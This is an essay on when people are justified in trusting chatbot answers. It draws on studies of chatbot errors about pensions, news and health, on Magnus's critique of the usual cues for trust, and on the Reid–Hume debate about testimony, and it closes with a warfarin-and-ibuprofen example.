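A chatbot that makes occasional mistakes may be good enough if someone notices them in time, which depends on the task as well as the chatbot. Someone who asks for help with a household budget can look over the result, but tax mistakes are harder to spot. 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 misstated a pension rule, an error that could have cost a user £17,500, and that a model invented a rule letting people stop repaying student loans by moving abroad. It quotes Sarah Coles of the investment company AJ Bell, who said that clients had asked some advisers whether following strange advice from an AI had already got them into trouble.

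The errors in Forum AI's test were often small and precise, such as a stock price off by a few dollars or a market date off by a day. Large errors are easier to catch, and so may do less harm. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the Open Data Institute noted in its research on British public services that people follow wrong advice from automated systems because they miss the signs of error or think the system knows better than they do.

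Marchal and colleagues propose that an AI system should be able to supply an audit trail for its claims that sets out the evidence, how the system chose it, and what would show the conclusion to be wrong. This would help an expert more than it would help the woman on warfarin, but she would benefit if experts used it to find and correct errors before she asked.

Even a published correction may not change a chatbot's answers. After Full Fact published its article on the fake picture of Earth, two versions of Gemini still said the picture was real. However, NPR reports that Wack and other researchers found fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they are in its training text.

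#### Why the usual signs fail

Most people catch errors by noticing that something about a source seems wrong. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus considers five ways people decide whether to believe what they read online, and argues that none works well with chatbots.

One way to judge an answer is by its style. A person who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, so fluency is evidence of knowledge. A language model learns the style directly from text and can write like a physicist whether or not what it writes is true. Forum AI's results suggest that style can even mislead. The company states in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried errors.

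People also ask whether a claim is plausible. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", and it replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone who had read the question could reject that answer, because two of the names don't match. But a claim that merely sounds plausible needs further support, such as a person who sincerely asserts it. Magnus argues that chatbots can't provide this support, because they don't distinguish asserting from guessing.

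Testing a chatbot on familiar subjects fails to show whether it is reliable on unfamiliar ones. If a historian is right about everything a reader already knows, the reader can trust her on the rest, because it would be a coincidence if her knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did. With a chatbot, this may not be a coincidence. Users tend to know most about popular subjects, which the training text also covers best, so a user who checks what she knows is likely to check where the chatbot is strongest. For example, ChatGPT gave Magnus a good account of the argument from inductive risk, which philosophers have discussed at length, but a terrible one of the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, which appears in only a handful of papers.

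The argument about authority is weaker. Magnus holds that a chatbot can't be an authority because it has a model of what people say, but no model of the world. But researchers trained a language model on records of Othello games and found that it represented the state of the board internally. Magnus answers that a chatbot learns about Othello from everything people write, including criticism of Shakespeare's play, and that some of this will eventually lead it astray. This is a reason to expect occasional errors, but it can't show how common they are. A chatbot that had passed a long test on drug interactions would have some authority on that subject, even if it had no model of the world.

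The last method is to consult several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once, and that someone who also consults traditional sources doesn't need the chatbot. Later evidence counts against both claims. Kalai and colleagues reduced wrong answers by having each model abstain when its own two answers disagreed. Suzgun and colleagues found that different chatbots drew on noticeably different sources, so agreement between them is some evidence that an answer is right. Chatbots can also find traditional sources that a user would have missed. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that some conspiracy theories had been debunked only in Turkish, and that a chatbot found and summarised the debunkings for him.

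Magnus also doubts that a chatbot has a single error rate, because the rate changes with the model, the subject and the wording. That is true, but it is a reason to state all three along with the rate. The examples come from ChatGPT in 2023, and Magnus presents the argument as a challenge rather than a proof that nobody can trust a chatbot. Magnus concludes that, in practice, people shouldn't trust one without a reason they can explain clearly.

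### Is there a right to believe a chatbot?

That conclusion conflicts with the view of Reid's successors that listeners have a right to believe what they are told by default. Whether the right covers chatbots depends on where it comes from.

The right to believe people without evidence that they are truthful might come from need. A small child can't check whether adults are truthful before believing them, because she needs their help to learn the words she would use to check. Without that right, children could hardly learn anything. But chatbot users aren't in that position, because they can already read, have other sources, and can test the chatbot on questions whose answers they can look up.

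Or it might come from vigilance. Perhaps a listener is entitled to believe by default because she would usually notice if something were wrong, even without consciously checking. Magnus's argument is a serious problem for extending this to chatbots, because a listener who relies on fluency and tone will notice very little.

A defender could say that the right applies to any apparent statement of fact, and that doubts about the source matter only if they defeat that right. Knowing that chatbots sometimes make mistakes can't be enough to defeat it, because everyone knows that people do too, but knowing that chatbots often fail on similar questions could be enough. A man who has read about Saturn's test has good reason to check a chatbot's answer about his pension before acting on it. Because most of the failures were omissions, he has more reason to doubt that the answer is complete than to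 doubt any one statement in it.

People seem to need a reason to trust a chatbot on each range of questions, but such reasons are often easy to get. Magnus believes an online shop's website when it shows a product as out of stock, without confirming this elsewhere. Most people could justify that belief by saying that the page depends on the shop's stock records and the shop wants to sell things. Someone who has often checked a chatbot's answers to common questions and found them right has a similar reason to believe its next answer to a common question, but not what it tells her about an obscure tax rule.

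The two views differ most over someone using a chatbot for the first time who knows nothing about it. Reid's successors could allow her to believe its answer, while Hume's would tell her to find out more first. The views differ little over people with some experience of chatbots.

### The ibuprofen answer

The chatbot correctly told the woman on warfarin that taking ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding, but one correct answer doesn't settle whether it is reliable about drugs. None of these tests measured errors about how pairs of drugs interact. beSpacific's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) gives a figure for health questions in general, which is weak evidence about one of the best-known drug interactions. The chatbot probably makes few errors on common pairs, but checking this would require testing it on at least a few hundred pairs.

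She can partly test for consistency herself by starting a new conversation and rephrasing the question as though she expects to hear that the tablets are safe. If the chatbot gives the same warning, she has better evidence than one answer gave her, though it could still be making the same error every time.

The chatbot sounded confident, and in this case its confidence was justified. But chatbots sound confident about nearly everything, so she can't take its tone as a sign that it is right. It cited no document, so its answer doesn't meet the condition about citations. If it had cited the NHS page, she could have checked the warning there.

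The answer does best on how easily someone can catch an error. She could check it with a pharmacist, the leaflet in the packet or the NHS page in a minute or two, before she swallows anything. If the warning had been false, following it until she checked would have left her with little worse than a sore back. If the chatbot had told her that the tablets were safe, checking would have been just as easy, but she would have had less reason to think of it, and skipping it would have been much riskier.
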